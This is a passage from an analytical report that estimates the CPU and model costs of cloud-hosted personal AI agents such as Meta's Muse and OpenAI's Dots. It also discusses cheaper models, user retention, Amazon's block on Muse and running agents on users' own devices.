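| Nine vCPUs, running all month | $324 | $28 | 92% |
| Nine vCPUs, running one hour a day | $13.50 | $28 | 33% |

The CPU can therefore be most of the cost or a small part of it, depending mainly on whether the company shuts the machine down when the agent is idle. About $5 of the $28 for the model also pays for CPUs, because the rented server comes with 24 vCPUs per GPU.

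The prices date from spring 2026, and the shortage may have raised them since. The cost of running the model is a larger uncertainty. Yuan's tests used fairly small models, and those behind Muse and Dots are probably much more expensive to run. If an hour of model use cost ten times as much, a two-vCPU machine that ran one hour a day would be only about 1% of the total cost.

Large companies also pay far less than these rental prices. At the $10,000 a chip assumed earlier, with 128 Muse machines on each chip, the CPU costs $78 per machine, or about $1.60 a month over four years, compared with $72 a month in the table. Memory, electricity, buildings and the rest of the server would add substantially to that, but Meta would still pay much less than a customer renting one machine. OpenAI may pay more than Meta if it rents its CPUs from cloud companies, which add their own profit.

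Even with large discounts, the cost of running a nine-vCPU machine day and night would be hard to cover with a $20 subscription. At a third of the rental price, the machine would cost $108 a month, excluding model usage. OpenAI almost certainly shares each processor among several users or stops idle machines, which reduces the number of CPUs it needs.

### Smaller models

OpenAI began to address the cost of Dots on November 3, the day after Fry's remark, when it announced a system that sends each task to a suitable model. Until then, GPT-6 Astra had handled every task. The models now include GPT-6.1 Terra, which is smaller and needs less computing power. A dot can use Terra to sort a newsletter and save Astra for rearranging a trip.

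The saving depends on how much work the smaller model can take over. If it handles 60% of the work at a seventh of the cost, the total cost of running the models falls by about half. Sending the remaining 40% to a smaller model would save more, but the agent might make mistakes and have to repeat tasks.

A month later, OpenAI opened Dots to the $20 Plus plan. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Fry said in November that reaching a mass audience would take a breakthrough in efficiency, and that OpenAI says it has now made one. According to the company, its new GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks in LifeVal, OpenAI's own test of errands such as ordering groceries and booking classes.

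The one-seventh figure comes from OpenAI's own test of its own model. The company's decision to include Dots in Plus at no extra charge gives the efficiency claim some support, since it would be expensive if the savings weren't real. But OpenAI may still be losing money on these users to compete with Muse. Forlini cites a report that the company expects to burn through $45 billion in cash in 2026, so a low price doesn't prove that the cost is low.

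Samir Ahmed, who led the work on Dots, credited the wider release to the "capability and token efficiency of our models". The improvements OpenAI has described all concern the models, which suggests that the models, rather than the users' virtual machines, were the main expense. OpenAI may also have made the machines cheaper without announcing it.

Prices are falling elsewhere too. In October, Anthropic introduced Haiku 5.5 and cut prices by 90% to match OpenAI's Luna (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*). Those are list prices for developers, which a company can cut by accepting less profit. The lower prices still make it cheaper for startups without their own models to offer personal agents, and each new agent that runs in the cloud needs CPUs, whether from AMD, Intel or another supplier.

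### When cheaper models raise CPU demand

Suppose a company budgets $10 a month for each subscriber's computing, and the agent's machine has nine vCPUs and runs only while the agent is working. At the prices in the example, the model costs 92 cents an hour and the machine 45 cents, so $10 pays for about 7 hours of work. If the model's cost falls to a seventh of that, $10 pays for about 17 hours. Monthly spending on GPUs for the model drops from about $6.70 to $2.30, but the agent uses more than twice as much CPU time.

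Further savings on the model would then matter less, because the machine would already make up 77% of the hourly cost. Even if the model were free, the $10 would buy only 22 hours. The company would save more by sharing its CPUs better.

Cheaper models can also raise demand by bringing in people who wouldn't pay $100 a month. If a lower price attracted ten times as many subscribers and each used half as much CPU time as the early ones, total CPU use would be five times as high. Early subscribers to an expensive plan probably use their agents more than average. OpenAI told reporters that Pro users were its "power user audience", so multiplying their use by the number of Plus subscribers would probably overstate total use.

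New features could also lead dots to take on many more jobs. Ortiz reports that OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses and have them join meetings, take notes and start follow-up work. These jobs come from the user's everyday email and calendar, so the user wouldn't have to think of them.

But cheaper models won't raise CPU demand if users have nothing more for their agents to do. The month-long price check takes the same CPU time whether the model is cheap or expensive. In that case, the company saves money, which SpaceX or OpenAI might welcome. A company could also spend its savings on a more capable model for the same number of tasks, which would give GPUs more work but change little for the CPUs that run the tools.

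Better models can even reduce CPU use, because an agent that finds the right page on the first try loads fewer pages than one that needs five attempts. OpenAI says its GPT-6.2 models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Some of that reduction may come from making fewer tool calls, but a model can also save tokens by reasoning more briefly before each call.

Meta is aiming for a tenfold gain in efficiency, but the net effect on CPU demand is uncertain because the gain may apply only to the model. If it also applied to virtual machines, Muse could grow from 10 million users to 100 million without more CPUs, as long as each person used it as much as before. If it didn't, the same growth would take ten times as many CPUs.

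### How many users stay, and where

By its second week, Muse had lost more than three-quarters of its new American users. Ammon News' *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's estimates:

| New US users still using the app | After 7 days | After 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | 30% | 23% |
| Average of rivals such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | 19% | 16% |

Muse kept more of its users than the chatbots did, though the comparison may be biased in its favor. Most people who were keen to try ChatGPT installed it years ago, so its newest users may be less interested than Muse's first users. Meta's heavy advertising probably had the opposite effect, by drawing less interested people to Muse.

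Muse also reached 2.5 million daily users for the first time on October 16, up 15% from a week earlier. New downloads could explain that growth even if earlier users were leaving. The daily figure will be a better sign of how many people use the agent habitually when Meta spends less on advertising.

App retention is an imperfect measure of CPU demand, however, because scheduled jobs can keep running after a user stops opening the Muse app. App estimates may also miss people who use Muse through WhatsApp or the web.

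Availability by country also limits growth. Muse's 10 million accounts were all in North America, and Dots reached Europe late, a delay Ortiz attributes to regulatory approvals. Enterprise customers can use Dots at no extra cost until January 13, so business use may be higher this winter than after they have to pay.

### Amazon's block

Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse assistant from its store since September 20. It had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

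Another reason is advertising, which earns Amazon $68.6 billion a year, nearly 10% of its revenue. An agent that goes straight to a product may never show its owner an ad. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reported on November 25 that the companies were negotiating over ads and search results, with no certainty of a deal. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that outside agents could have access if they offered a "fair exchange of value".

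Amazon's block matters a lot to Muse because shopping is its most common use, according to Zuckerberg. Muse can't run errands on Amazon, and Meta loses its cut of those transactions, which could help pay for free users' machines. If Meta paid Amazon for access, Muse could run those errands again, but Meta would recover less of the income.

A deal wouldn't necessarily add much CPU work. How Muse would connect to Amazon is still under discussion. If Amazon let Muse request a price directly, each check would take a small fraction of the processor time needed to load the page in a browser. Rike and Buchanan report that Meta, the AI company Sierra and many others agreed in October on a standard for agents in online shopping, which could have the same effect at other stores. Easier access might also lead people to shop more through their agents, so total CPU use could rise or fall.

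### Agents on the user's own device

A company can avoid the cost of a cloud machine by running the agent's tools on a computer the user already owns, as OpenClaw does by default and Dots can do with permission. In the example above, this would save $3 to $324 a month per user, but the company would still pay $28 for the model unless the user's computer could run that too.

The user's computer then has to be on when the agent needs it. A closed laptop can't check a price at 3 a.m., and constant background work drains a phone's battery. Local tools are therefore better suited to tasks people do at their desks, such as sorting files, than to the month-long errands that Muse and Dots advertise. A company could run the agent on the laptop while it is open and on a small cloud machine the rest of the time. That would reduce the need for server CPUs most during the day, when people are at their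 computers and the companies' servers are likely to be busiest.
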